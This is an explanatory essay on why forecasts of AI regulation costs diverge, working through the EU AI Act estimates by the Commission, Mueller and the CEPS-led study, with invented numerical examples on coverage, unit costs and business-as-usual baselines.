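# Why ex ante estimates of AI regulation costs disagree so widely

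## What a forecast of regulatory cost consists of

When a government proposes a new rule for business, somebody usually publishes an ex ante estimate, which is a forecast of the rule's cost made before it takes effect. An ex post estimate is a measurement of what the rule cost after firms had to comply. Many governments publish their own forecast alongside the proposal in an impact assessment, a document that sets out the expected costs and benefits. Industry associations and think tanks also publish forecasts, which often differ greatly from the government's.

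The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, drew forecasts of both sorts. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put the cost of compliance at €100 million to €500 million for 2025. Three months later, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) put the cost at €31 billion over five years. Benjamin Mueller was an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, which belongs to a US think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry.

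The two figures differ by a factor of roughly 60 to 300, partly because €31 billion is a cumulative total and the Commission's range is for a single year. Mueller's figure for 2025 alone was a little over €10 billion, which is still at least twenty times the Commission's. Both estimates use numbers from the same study.

### The arithmetic

Almost every forecast of this kind reduces to one multiplication:

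**total cost = covered units × (unit cost − what firms would spend anyway) × years**

The covered units are the firms or AI systems that the rule applies to, and coverage is the number of these units. The unit cost is the estimated annual cost of compliance for one unit. The subtraction is needed because most rules require some things that sensible firms already do. Economists use the term "business-as-usual factor" for the share of a required activity that firms would pay for without the rule.

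Take an invented rule under which employers must test their hiring software for errors every year. It covers 1,000 firms. Testing to the legal standard costs each of them €50,000 a year, but they would have spent €20,000 on testing regardless, so the business-as-usual factor is 40%. Over five years the rule costs 1,000 × €30,000 × 5, or €150 million. Here is what happens when a forecaster changes one input and leaves the rest alone:

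| Change | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 × (€50,000 − €20,000) × 5 | €150 million |
| The rule covers 3,000 firms | 3,000 × (€50,000 − €20,000) × 5 | €450 million |
| Firms would have spent nothing anyway | 1,000 × (€50,000 − €0) × 5 | €250 million |
| The unit cost is €100,000 | 1,000 × (€100,000 − €20,000) × 5 | €400 million |
| The forecaster counts one year | 1,000 × (€50,000 − €20,000) × 1 | €30 million |

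Doubling the unit cost more than doubles the total, because the deduction stays at €20,000. A forecaster who instead holds the business-as-usual factor at 40% would deduct €40,000 and get a total of €300 million. It's easy to miss which method a forecaster used.

Because the inputs are multiplied together, differences in them compound. A forecaster who expects 3,000 covered firms, a unit cost of €100,000 and no prior spending will estimate €1.5 billion over five years. Another who keeps the original inputs and reports a single year will estimate €30 million. The totals differ fiftyfold, though neither forecaster made an arithmetic error. A reader who has only the totals cannot tell which input is responsible, so the sensible first step with any published figure is to break it down into its inputs.

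### Kinds of cost

The formula treats every year alike, but real rules rarely cost the same each year. One-off costs fall mostly at the start, when staff read the law, lawyers advise on it and the firm buys software or writes new procedures. Recurring costs, such as an annual audit, continue while the rule is in force. Suppose each of the 1,000 firms spends an extra €60,000 on setup in the first year and an extra €18,000 on recurring costs in each of the five years. The five-year total is still €150 million, but the first year costs €78 million, the fifth costs €18 million and the average is €30 million. A forecaster could accurately quote any of these three figures as "the annual cost".

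Forecasters also discount future costs to their present value, because money due later counts for less than money due now. They divide a cost *n* years ahead by (1 + *r*)ⁿ, where *r* is the discount rate. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025), which its staff follow, sets *r* at 3% a year after inflation for costs to society and recommends also trying rates at least a percentage point higher and lower. At 3%, the five-year total above falls from €150 million to about €145 million, and the ten-year total from €240 million to about €218 million. Discounting matters a good deal for rules that run for half a century, but it cannot explain much of a twentyfold gap over five years.

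All the costs described so far are direct compliance costs, meaning what covered firms spend on staff, advice, testing and audits to meet a rule. These costs may lead a firm to raise its prices, drop a product or hire fewer people, and its customers and suppliers will then adjust. Forecasts of economy-wide cost try to include these indirect effects, usually with a computer model of the whole economy. Separating direct from indirect effects takes some judgement. Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC, 2025) treats an impact as likely to be direct if it falls on the businesses accountable for compliance, is generally immediate and unavoidable, and follows from the measure in relatively few logical steps.

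The economy-wide cost of a regulation can be smaller than the compliance cost, because some of what firms spend on compliance, such as auditors' fees, is income to other businesses. The European Commission cites a study of EU clean-air policy in which polluters' direct spending could exceed the loss to GDP, because the sectors that supply cleaner technology grew. Adding a GDP loss to compliance costs will generally count some of the same money twice. Headlines also confuse the two, as when Mueller wrote that the AI Act would cost "the European economy" €31 billion, a sum that consists of compliance costs.

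Within direct compliance costs, the Commission separates administrative costs, adjustment costs and fees. In its example of an air-quality law, keeping a register of emissions is an administrative cost, while fitting filters to meet the pollution limit is an adjustment cost because it changes how the factory works. For an AI developer, writing technical documentation would be an administrative cost and rebuilding a model on better data would be an adjustment cost. "Administrative burden" is the part of the administrative cost that firms bear solely because the law obliges them to, so it excludes, for example, the accounts that most businesses would keep anyway. A government can therefore accurately report a small administrative burden for a rule with large adjustment costs.

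Gross cost is the full price of the required activities, and net cost is what remains after deductions, but estimates differ in what they deduct. The formula above deducts business-as-usual spending. The Commission also uses "net" for the cost of new obligations minus the cost of old ones that the law abolishes, as when a single EU standard replaces 27 national ones. A net cost can be negative. For example, the Commission forecast savings of roughly €297 million to €433 million from a package of amendments that simplify the AI Act, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut*. The British government's headline measure, "equivalent annual net direct cost to business", is a yearly average, after deductions, of first-round costs to firms alone. It will nearly always be smaller than a cumulative gross figure for the same rule.

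These estimates can't show whether a rule is worth having, because they leave out the harm it prevents. The Commission's summary for the AI Act describes benefits such as legal certainty and public trust only in words, so it gives no figure to compare with the €100 million to €500 million cost.

### The standard cost model

The usual method for estimating paperwork costs is the standard cost model. An analyst estimates how long a task takes and multiplies that time by the hourly wage of the person who does it. This gives a unit cost, which the analyst multiplies by the number of firms and by how often each firm must do the task. The Commission's version adds 25% to wages for overheads by default, and subtracts the cost, calculated the same way, of any obligations that the new law removes.

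The European Commission illustrates the steps with a yearly form that takes an engineer 25 hours and a clerk 5 hours at each of 100,000 small and medium-sized firms. At invented wages of €40 an hour for the engineer and €20 for the clerk, which overheads raise to €50 and €25, each firm spends €1,250 on the engineer and €125 on the clerk. The form therefore costs all the firms €137.5 million a year. If national law would have required 60% of this work anyway, the administrative burden of the EU law is the other 40%, or €55 million.

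The method is transparent and inexpensive to use, which probably explains its popularity. Its main weakness is the time estimate. In the example, every extra hour of the engineer's time adds €5 million a year to the estimated cost. Analysts usually estimate the hours from surveys, interviews, or a similar task whose length they know. When the rule concerns a technology that few firms have used for long, the people surveyed or interviewed may never have done the task.

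By convention, the Commission's analysts assume that every covered firm complies in full, which makes the forecast higher than actual spending if some firms ignore the law. They also estimate costs for a "normally efficient" firm and exclude obvious outliers, which leaves out the cost of confusion and false starts. Nobody knows in general which effect is bigger.

The Commission's staff use a longer version of the same procedure to estimate adjustment costs. They list the requirements, count the affected firms, estimate what the work would cost a normally efficient firm, deduct business-as-usual spending, and scale the result up to all affected firms. They also consider whether costs will change over time as firms learn or technology improves. A forecaster who skips that step makes the static assumption that firms do not change products, suppliers or methods in response to the rule.

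The Commission warns in its handbook that, without reliable data, the model's results indicate only the relative size of compliance costs across policy options. The model is therefore decent for ranking drafts of a law, but a much weaker basis for a headline total, the form in which most people see its results.

### Who makes the forecasts, and when

In the EU, the earliest cost estimates often come from a contractor. For example, the Brussels research institute CEPS carried out the cost study for the AI Act in late 2020 with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone, according to CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). The resulting report, by Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, is *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*.

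The agency then makes its own choices in turning the contractor's numbers into an impact assessment. In August 2021, Haataja and Bryson pointed out in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* that the Commission's assessment left out some categories of cost that the contractors' study contained, and concluded that readers should treat the documents as separate sources. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews each Commission assessment, including its cost estimates, before the Commission publishes it with the proposed law.

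Think tanks and trade bodies tend to publish their estimates after that, while legislators are still negotiating and a large figure can influence them. Mueller's paper appeared in July 2021, Commission officials called its findings flawed, and CEPS published its own rebuttal in September. Another estimate appeared during negotiations in October 2026, this time over the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which could push European governments and companies to move their data off foreign cloud services. On the day EU digital ministers met in Ireland, Peters's *EU Cloud Sovereignty Carries Hidden €115 Billion Price Tag* (2026) announced, on behalf of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a forecast six times the Commission's. The €115 billion is a ten-year total, and the association's European arm, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, commissioned the study, according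 to Slashdot's *US Tech Giants Warn Europe* (2026).

The official forecast estimates the cost of the law as first proposed. The European Commission tells its staff that they cannot anticipate how legislators will amend a text or how 27 national governments will enforce it, and it leaves both out of its calculations. The AI Act that legislators adopted in 2024 places extensive duties on the makers of general-purpose AI models, on which developers build AI systems. The 2021 proposal had no such duties, so the Commission's range cannot include their cost.

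Forecasting doesn't stop once a law passes. In September 2026, Nagrath (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, published by the think tank to which Mueller's centre belongs, that the Act would burden US firms with significant compliance costs. Many of the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, the uses it lists as needing its main safeguards, had been due to apply on 2 August 2026. But an amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and the law firm DLA Piper says it sets a new timetable and eases some of the immediate deadlines. More than five years after the first forecasts, the figures for the Act's costliest obligations are still ex ante estimates.

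## The EU AI Act: totals from €1 billion to €31 billion out of one study

The Commission's estimate of €100 million to €500 million and Mueller's estimate of €31 billion both start from the cost chapter of the study Renda and colleagues wrote for the Commission. The chapter's yearly figures for 2021 to 2025 add up to between €1 billion and €31 billion, depending on the set of assumptions.

Because there was no draft law yet, the study estimated the cost of five requirements that the Commission had proposed for public consultation in a 2020 White Paper. The requirements covered training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy.

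### The price of one system

The German government's version of the standard cost model includes a table of the minutes a business needs for tasks such as checking data, filling in forms or holding a meeting, with longer times for more complex cases. Renda and colleagues listed the tasks each requirement would involve, estimated the minutes with the help of that table, and priced them at €32 an hour, the EU average for the information and communication sector. They then added the cost of the purchases and part-time staff a firm would need.

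| Requirement | Staff time | Cost of that time | Purchases and extra staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 hours | €2,763 | none | €2,763 |
| Record-keeping | 37 hours | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Information for users | 113 hours | €3,627 | none | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27 hours | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79 hours | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
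| All five | 343 hours | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

The original gives the 343 hours as 20,581.5 minutes. The €18,300 consists of €12,800 for a fifth of a full-time employee, €5,000 for security testing and €500 for software. The total of €29,277 a year is 17% of €170,000, which the team took as the cost of developing an average AI system.

The half-minute makes the estimate look more precise than it is. The largest item, the fifth of an employee, is the team's own assumption. Half of it is for human oversight, which they admitted did not fit the standard table because nobody knew how much oversight the law would require. They also priced outside security experts at about €200 an hour for 30 hours, which comes to €6,000, but entered €5,000.

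Some of their other choices lower the estimate. Industry experts told them that €32 an hour was too low for AI staff, but they kept that wage because those experts worked in the EU's richer economies. Doubling the wage for the 343 hours alone would raise the unit cost to about €40,000, or 24% of the price of the system. They also left out lawyers and consultants, whose fees ranged from €250 to €1,600 an hour, because they said the need for such advice varies too much between firms. Many companies had told them that they would need legal advice for every requirement.

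### Turning a market forecast into a number of systems

Renda and colleagues never counted AI systems. They took forecasts of what the EU would spend on AI each year and divided by the price of an average system:

**number of AI units = EU spending on AI ÷ €170,000**

An "AI unit" is €170,000 worth of AI, whatever form it takes. In the study's example, one developer sells the same system to three customers for €50,000 each, a second builds a system for €190,000, and a third builds an advanced one for €340,000. Customers spend €680,000 in total on these three systems, which count as four units.

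Multiplying the units by €29,277 always gives 17.2% of spending, so the real number of systems does not affect the total. The team therefore regarded the €170,000 price as "of secondary importance". They had asked experts to judge compliance costs in relation to that price, and assumed the experts would have scaled the costs to match a different one. This holds only if compliance work shrinks in proportion to the price of the system. If the average system cost €85,000 and still needed the same work, compliance would take 34% of spending and every total below would double. In the team's sources, the price of a customised system ranges from about €5,000 to €250,000.

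The spending figures come from forecasts of the world market by two research firms, Grand View Research (2020) and Allied Market Research (2018). The team took a starting value and a final value from each forecast, assumed steady exponential growth between them, and assigned 22% of the result to the EU, which was its share of the market for AI software. For 2025 this gave EU spending of €66.3 billion (about 390,000 units) on Grand View's forecast and €31.7 billion (about 186,000 units) on Allied's. The team thought the higher forecast more likely because it was newer and accounted for the pandemic's push towards digital tools, but kept the lower one in case that push turned out to be a bubble.

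The €29,277 is an annual cost, and much of it, such as the part-time staff, would recur for as long as a system stays in use. But the method applies it only to each year's spending, so a system that a firm bought in 2022 and still ran in 2025 adds to the 2025 total only if the firm spent money on it again that year. The estimates for later years are therefore probably too low.

### Five totals from the same tables

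The totals in the last column are sums of the study's yearly EU cost figures, in billions of euros.

| Assumptions | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All systems, higher market forecast, nothing deducted | 2.66 | 3.83 | 5.51 | 7.93 | 11.41 | 31.3 |
| The same, less business-as-usual spending | 2.41 | 3.45 | 4.79 | 6.30 | 7.26 | 24.2 |
| The same, but only 10% of systems covered | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 2.4 |
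| The same, with the lower market forecast | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 10% of systems, higher forecast, plus conformity assessment | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 1.14 | 1.45 | 4.4 |

The €24.2 billion estimate is the €31.3 billion estimate minus what firms would have spent anyway. The team had no direct data on this spending, so they ranked 17 sectors by how heavily each relies on data and assumed that data-heavy sectors were better prepared. They assumed that the IT sector, which ranked first, would avoid half of the compliance cost and that the others would avoid proportionally less. They then let the other sectors catch up with IT as they learned the rules, so the deduction grows from about 9% in 2021 to 36% in 2025. This growth comes from the assumption about learning, not from what firms would have done without the law, but the study counts both under one factor.

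The fall from €24.2 billion to €2.4 billion comes from a single assumption, that the main requirements would apply to 10% of AI systems, the high-risk ones. Without the business-as-usual deduction, 10% coverage would give €3.1 billion, so the coverage assumption matters far more than the baseline. It is also the least supported assumption. Renda and colleagues wrote that the actual proportion was unknown and would depend on how the law defined high risk.

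Using the lower market forecast cuts the total from €2.4 billion to €1.0 billion. The highest total in the table is about thirty times the lowest, even though every row uses the same unit cost.

The last row adds conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the legal requirements. The team modelled it on EU product law, under which a notified body (an independent organisation that a government has authorised to inspect products) examines a sample of the product. They estimated that a new examination would cost €23,000 per system, but that the AI part would cost €16,800 if the product already had to be examined for another reason, as a medical device does. They assumed that 70% of systems were in that position, which gives an average of €18,660. This adds €2.0 billion over five years, with no deduction for business as usual.

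That €2.0 billion looks unreliable, because the team's interviewees said that notified bodies rarely or never examine software in this way. Testing software exhaustively is nearly impossible, and the bodies worry about liability for defects they miss. They usually audit the firm's quality management system instead, meaning its documented procedures for controlling how it designs, tests and monitors its products. The study estimates that setting up such a system from nothing and getting one product through would cost €193,000 to €330,000, which none of the five totals includes.

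The total also depends on whether it covers the EU or the whole world. The study's worldwide figures, before any deductions, add up to €142 billion for the same five years. An EU law would not reach most of that spending, but the executive summary gives the worldwide total for high-risk systems in 2025, €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion, while the EU total appears only in the body of the report.

### How the €31 billion figure arose, and the argument over it

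Mueller's total matches the top row of the table. *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, the press release for his paper, gives the cost as €10.9 billion a year by 2025, a little under the study's €11.4 billion. He regarded the total as incomplete because it left out the growth Europe would lose if firms invested less in AI or start-ups moved abroad.

In its rebuttal, CEPS wrote that he had probably multiplied the 17% by the highest estimate of all EU investment in AI from 2021 to 2025. The arithmetic supports this, since that estimate is €182 billion and 17% of it is €30.9 billion.

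CEPS had two main objections. One was that the calculation counts the cost of the Act's main requirements for every AI system in Europe, although they apply only to high-risk systems. The other was that the 17% applies to a firm that does none of the required work already, while most firms do some of it, such as checking that their systems are accurate. CEPS also complained that Mueller had attributed the contractors' figures to the Commission's impact assessment and had cited page numbers that do not exist in that document.

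Mueller's misreading is somewhat understandable, because the study's conclusion opens by putting the cost of the proposed regulation at "roughly 17% of total AI investment cost" and doesn't mention high-risk systems until the next sentence. But the tables and the proposed law both make the restriction to high-risk systems clear.

His published replies were to the Commission, which had made much the same objections. He told Tech Monitor that the sectors on the Act's high-risk list make up as much as 35% of the European economy, that the 10% assumption was arbitrary, and that the share would if anything grow, since regulators could add to the list. The Commission's official responded that not every AI application in a listed sector counts as high-risk. CEPS gave the example of education, where the proposal covered only systems that assess students or decide who gets access.

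Mueller may have been right that 10% was too low a share of AI spending to count as high-risk, but his reply doesn't support his total. If the share were 35%, the top row would fall from €31.3 billion to €11.0 billion, and to €8.5 billion after the business-as-usual deduction. The €31 billion total assumes that the law covers all AI, including spam filters and video games, and that no firm was already doing any of the required work. Mueller seems to have recognised that the disagreement was about coverage. "The debate rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk," he said in *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the parent body of his centre.

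He also said there that his figure took account of the cost of a quality management system. That can hardly be true of the €31 billion, because the five requirements alone produce that total. His statement does fit his separate claim that a small firm could face a bill of €400,000 for one high-risk product.

On business as usual, the Commission's official argued that firms have to make their products robust and accurate anyway to sell them. Mueller replied that if this were so, "surely that undermines the need for the law in the first place." The official answered that fundamental rights and safety cannot depend on the good will of companies. The Commission's own estimate relies on the business-as-usual argument more heavily than the contractors' study does.

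### What the Commission kept of the €29,277

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) counts only three of the five requirements as a cost to the firms that supply AI systems.

| Requirement | Cost in the study | Treatment by the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Kept |
| Record-keeping | €4,390 | Kept |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Kept |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Left out as normal business practice |
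| Human oversight | €7,764 | Assigned to the system's users |

The remaining three total €10,780. The Commission's staff then reduced this by about a third to account for business as usual, which gave €6,000 to €7,000 per system by 2025. They described that as roughly 4–5% of the €170,000 price, although it is 3.5–4.1%. They applied 4–5% to the higher market forecast of about €65 billion and got about €3 billion for all AI in 2025. They estimated that 5–15% of applications would be high-risk, which gives €150 million to €450 million, and published this as €100 million to €500 million.

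Three adjustments explain the gap between the two headline figures for 2025. The study's €11.4 billion for that year is close to Mueller's number. Covering only 10% of systems divides it by 10, keeping three of the five requirements divides it by a further 2.7, and the business-as-usual deduction divides it by a further 1.6. The result is about €270 million, well inside the Commission's range. The contractors' own figure for 2025, with all five requirements and 10% coverage, is €726 million, which is above the top of that range.

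Moving human oversight to users shifts the cost to them. The European Commission estimated it at €5,000 to €8,000 a year per system where oversight is appropriate. It noted under its summary table that the totals exclude this cost, and did not estimate a separate total for it. The study's higher forecast is about 39,000 high-risk units in 2025. If each had a single user who spent €7,764 on oversight, users would pay about €300 million, as much as the middle of the range for suppliers. The extra spending would be higher if systems had several users, but it could also be much lower, because some users, such as banks with loan officers, would have people checking the decisions anyway.

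Leaving out robustness and accuracy is harder to defend. Most suppliers probably test whether their products work, but the Commission's staff acknowledged that those who don't would face the full €10,733. The staff did not estimate how many such suppliers there were, so the total includes nothing for them. Mueller's retort has some force here. If nearly every firm already meets the standard, the requirement would cost little, but it would also achieve little. Any benefit must come from firms that fall short and have to pay to comply, so an assessment that counts the benefit should also count those firms' costs.

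The Commission's staff also seem to have made the same deduction twice. The contractors' 36% reduction for 2025 applied to the cost of all five requirements. Robustness and accuracy makes up 37% of that cost, so removing it already cuts about as much as the contractors' whole discount, but the staff then took another third off what was left. Had they applied the 36% once to everything a supplier pays for, including robustness and accuracy, they would have got about €13,700 per system, twice their figure. One can argue that the contractors' discount was too small, since they based it on how sectors handle data and not on how carefully they test, but the staff did not make that argument.

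The Commission's estimate for outside checks is also lower. The contractors assumed that every high-risk system would go through a notified body, at a cost of €727 million in 2025. Under the Commission's proposal, most suppliers would do the check themselves. Notified bodies would assess only AI safety components in products that already need such an assessment, and systems for identifying people remotely in public places by their faces or other physical traits. The Commission put the cost of a document review for these systems at €3,000 to €7,500 and the total at around €100 million a year. The Commission's figure is better because it is based on the procedure in the proposed law, which did not exist when the contractors made their estimate.

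The assessment is weaker on quality management systems. The Commission's staff reasoned that companies already subject to outside assessment have one, and that no customer would buy a public facial recognition system from a company without one. But the proposal required one from every provider of a high-risk system, including a start-up that sells recruitment software and checks its own compliance, and the assessment doesn't estimate the cost for such a start-up. Commission staff told the journalist who wrote the article on ITIF's site that including the cost would be "misleading", because most companies making AI systems already had such procedures.

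The European Commission called its figures maximums and expected real costs to be lower, because companies with risky products take more care than average whether or not the law requires it. That may be right for the three requirements it priced. But €500 million is not a convincing maximum for what the Act would cost everyone involved, because it leaves out the costs of oversight by users, of suppliers with poor testing, and of firms that have to build a quality management system from scratch.

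### What happened to the dates and the market

Every forecast in the dispute assumed that the law would take effect quickly. Renda and colleagues expected it to do so in 2022. If CEPS is right about Mueller's method, his five-year total of €31 billion starts even earlier and includes €2.7 billion for 2021, when the Act was only a proposal.

The EU adopted the Act only in June 2024, according to a study for the European Parliament. Even before the EU amended the timetable, the main duties for high-risk systems were not due until August 2026, so the law required no spending on them from 2021 to 2025. Forecasts for that period ranged from €1 billion to €31 billion. Some firms will have spent money on preparing.

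The total depends heavily on the years it covers. In the higher market forecast, EU spending grows by 44% a year. If that growth continued to 2030, with the same rule, unit cost, 10% coverage and 36% deduction, the study's method would put the cost for 2026 to 2030 at about €12 billion, five times the €2.4 billion for 2021 to 2025. Ten years of growth at 44% is unlikely, so the €12 billion is not a prediction, but it shows that a five-year total from 2021 is a poor guide to the five years after the duties begin. The comparison doesn't show whether €29,277 or €6,000 was the better estimate for one system, since nobody has yet had to comply in full.

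The old €31 billion total is still cited. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which cites sources from 2025, has it in the headline and lists the contractors' study among its references. By 2025, most of the period the figure covers had passed.

The market forecasts are harder to check. For 2022 they implied EU spending of €8.4 billion or €22.2 billion. The research firm IDC expected European spending of $22 billion that year, according to Digitalisation World's *European spending on Artificial Intelligence to reach $22 billion*. At the study's exchange rate this is €18.7 billion, nearer the higher forecast. But IDC's number was also a forecast, made in 2021, and it covered Europe, which is larger than the EU. Knowing which forecast came closer would require measured EU spending for 2025, based on the definition of AI that Grand View or Allied used.

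Differences in how forecasters define AI could easily change the result substantially. For 2020, Grand View put the world market at €48.8 billion, about three times Allied's €15.8 billion. IDC's figure, which Renda and colleagues cite in an annex, was $156.5 billion (about €133 billion), nearly three times the Grand View figure they used as their upper bound. IDC's numbers also cast doubt on the EU's 22% share. If IDC defined AI the same way in both forecasts, its $22 billion for Europe in 2022 was at most 14% of the world market, and using that share would cut all of the study's EU totals by more than a third.

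Even an accurate figure for spending would not give the number of high-risk systems. The study's method counts every €170,000 spent as one more system with its own documentation and testing. That shortcut was tolerable for custom-built software but suits general-purpose models much less well, because a company that spends €170,000 on chatbot subscriptions has not built anything that would require it to write technical documentation. If a large part of EU spending now takes that form, the market could have reached the higher forecast while the number of systems that the Act covers stayed far below what that forecast implies.

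## Choosing the baseline: what firms would have spent anyway

The Commission and Mueller disagreed partly over how much of the AI Act's required work companies would have done without a law. Every forecaster has to construct this baseline of what would have happened without the rule, because nobody can observe it, even after the rule takes effect.

### What the official guidance asks for

US federal agencies follow Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's manual for regulatory analysis. The office published a new version in November 2023 but went back to the 2003 text in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, after the White House (2025) ordered it to. Under the 2003 text, an agency's baseline is its best assessment of how the world would look without the rule. The agency may assume that the future will resemble the present where that is reasonable,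 but it should consider how markets and other regulations will change and how well firms obey existing rules. If several baselines are plausible and the choice matters, it should consider measuring costs and benefits against each.

The European Commission asks its staff to use a "no-policy-change" scenario as the baseline. The scenario includes the national, EU and global policies they expect to remain in force, along with trends such as economic growth and new technology. Staff may also include Commission proposals that legislators haven't adopted yet. They should compare a future year with the rule to the same year without it, not to the present.

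The toolbox illustrates this with a rule that makes cars 10% more fuel-efficient. If people drive as much as before, emissions fall by about 10%. If they drive 20% more for unrelated reasons, emissions end up 8% higher than today. Without the rule, emissions would have risen by 20%, so a comparison with today would wrongly suggest that the rule failed.

This guidance still leaves forecasters a lot of discretion, most of all when a law has an expiry date. Commission staff may assume that the law will lapse, so that renewing it carries its full cost, or that the current policy will continue, so that renewing it costs nothing. The toolbox bases the choice on whether the law works and how committed politicians are to it, which are both unrelated to what firms will spend.

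Overlapping laws raise a similar problem. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act listed existing laws on fundamental rights, product safety and liability. A forecaster should deduct work that those laws already require, but firms don't always obey them. If the new law finally makes a firm keep records that existing law already required, a forecaster who assumes the firm was complying will count no extra cost, while one who starts from what the firm was actually doing will count the full cost.

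### How the AI Act study calculated its deduction

Renda and colleagues based their business-as-usual deduction on how heavily each sector relies on data, using a data-intensity index that van der Marel and colleagues published in 2016.

They first updated the scores to 2020. An EU index of how far businesses had adopted digital technology had risen by about 25%, so they raised the scores by 16% for the IT sector, which ranked highest, and by up to 40% for the sectors furthest behind. They then divided each sector's score by IT's to get a "preparedness" level, and gave the sector that fraction of IT's 50% deduction:

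**deduction = 50% × (sector's data intensity ÷ IT's data intensity)**

For transport this gives 50% × (0.0416 ÷ 0.3697), or 5.6%. Finally, they raised every other sector's preparedness each year, capping it at IT's level. The increase was 5% in 2021 and twice that the next year. It then jumped to 50% in 2023 and grew by 25 percentage points in each of the following two years, reaching 100% in 2025. These increases compound, so a sector that never reaches IT's level becomes about six times as prepared in five years.

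| Sector | Data intensity, 2016 | Estimate for 2020 | Deduction, 2020 | Deduction, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT | 0.318 | 0.370 | 50% | 50% |
| Finance and insurance | 0.050 | 0.062 | 8% | 50% |
| Hotels and restaurants | 0.048 | 0.060 | 8% | 49% |
| Health | 0.040 | 0.052 | 7% | 43% |
| Transport | 0.032 | 0.042 | 6% | 34% |
| Manufacturing | 0.024 | 0.031 | 4% | 26% |
| Farming, forestry and fishing | 0.007 | 0.010 | 1% | 8% |

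The average deduction for what firms would have spent anyway, weighted by each sector's share of the cost, is 9% in 2020 and 36% in 2025. The 2025 deduction lowers the yearly cost per system from €29,277 to €18,629.

The ranking is a poor guide to readiness for AI rules. It puts hotels and restaurants ahead of hospitals, and well ahead of manufacturers. Yet manufacturers of lifts, machinery and medical devices already write technical files and have their products assessed under EU safety law. That work is much closer to what the AI Act requires than handling a lot of customer data is. The error matters because manufacturing bears 23% of the estimated cost in 2025, more than any other sector. If manufacturing had the same 50% deduction as IT, the total for all AI systems that year would fall from €7.3 billion to €6.7 billion.

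Data intensity is also relevant to only some of the work. Training data and record-keeping, the requirements closest to ordinary data management, make up 24% of the unit cost, while human oversight and robustness make up 63%. A bank that has managed customer records carefully may never have tested whether someone can trick its credit model, but the study applies the same deduction to both tasks.

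The 50% ceiling is an assumption, and the deduction is proportional to it. With 10% of systems covered, the study's estimate for 2025 is €726 million. A ceiling of 25% would give about €930 million, and one of 75% about €520 million.

The growth from 9% to 36% is the weakest part because it comes from firms learning the law's requirements. The team explained in a footnote that the biggest increase should come in 2023 because the law would probably take effect in 2022. Learning can lower costs, but the savings belong in the unit cost, where a reader can check whether the amount is plausible. The extra deduction is worth almost €8,000 per system, nearly three-quarters of the €10,977 the study allows for staff time. Practice probably makes some tasks quicker, but not by that much, and it would do little to reduce the cost of buying a security test.

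Without the growth, the estimate for all systems in 2025 would be a little over €10 billion, not €7.3 billion. The Commission's staff took about a third off their own unit cost for business as usual, so if they borrowed the contractors' rate, most of their deduction is also for learning. The true share in 2021 could still have been well above 36%, rather than 9%, because many developers test and document their systems for commercial reasons. The study had no data to settle this. A survey of which firms already did each of the five kinds of work would have been far more informative than an index of data use.

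### If firms already do the work, why have the law?

Mueller replied to the Commission that a law requiring what firms already do is unnecessary. The Commission's official answered that rights and safety cannot depend on the good will of companies. Each is right in some cases, and some arithmetic shows which.

In another version of the invented rule on hiring software, some of the 1,000 firms already test to the legal standard and the others don't test at all. Each firm that starts testing spends €50,000 a year and prevents €80,000 worth of harm. If 40% of firms already test, the rule makes 600 firms start, which costs €30 million and prevents €48 million of harm. If 90% already test, the rule costs €5 million and prevents €8 million of harm. When more firms already test, the rule's cost and benefit fall in the same proportion, so the benefit is 1.6 times the cost in both cases.

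The ratio stays the same only if firms that already test pay nothing. Most laws also require them to prove it, by keeping records in a set format or filing a report. Suppose the proof costs every firm €5,000 a year:

| Share already testing | Firms that start | Cost of new testing | Cost of proof | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 600 | €30m | €5m | €48m | €13m |
| 80% | 200 | €10m | €5m | €16m | €1m |
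| 90% | 100 | €5m | €5m | €8m | −€2m |

The rule stops being worthwhile once about 83% of firms already test, because those firms then spend more on proving that they test than the public gains from making the other firms do so. This is the strongest argument for Mueller's view. The Commission kept some costs of this kind, such as record-keeping, in its estimate for the AI Act.

In effect, the Commission replied that the firms that don't test are worse than average. That seems plausible, since a firm that tests only when the law forces it to may well have the most harmful software. If testing prevented €200,000 of harm at each of the last 100 firms, the bottom row would show a net benefit of €10 million. So a law can be worth having even if nearly everyone already complies, as long as the few who don't are dangerous enough. The Commission didn't put a value on the Act's benefits, so its assessment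 can't show whether the Act meets that condition.

Voluntary practice can also decline, for example if competitors save money by testing less. In that case the law will cost more than forecast and prevent more harm. A forecaster can't assume that good practice will last when estimating costs but collapse when estimating benefits.

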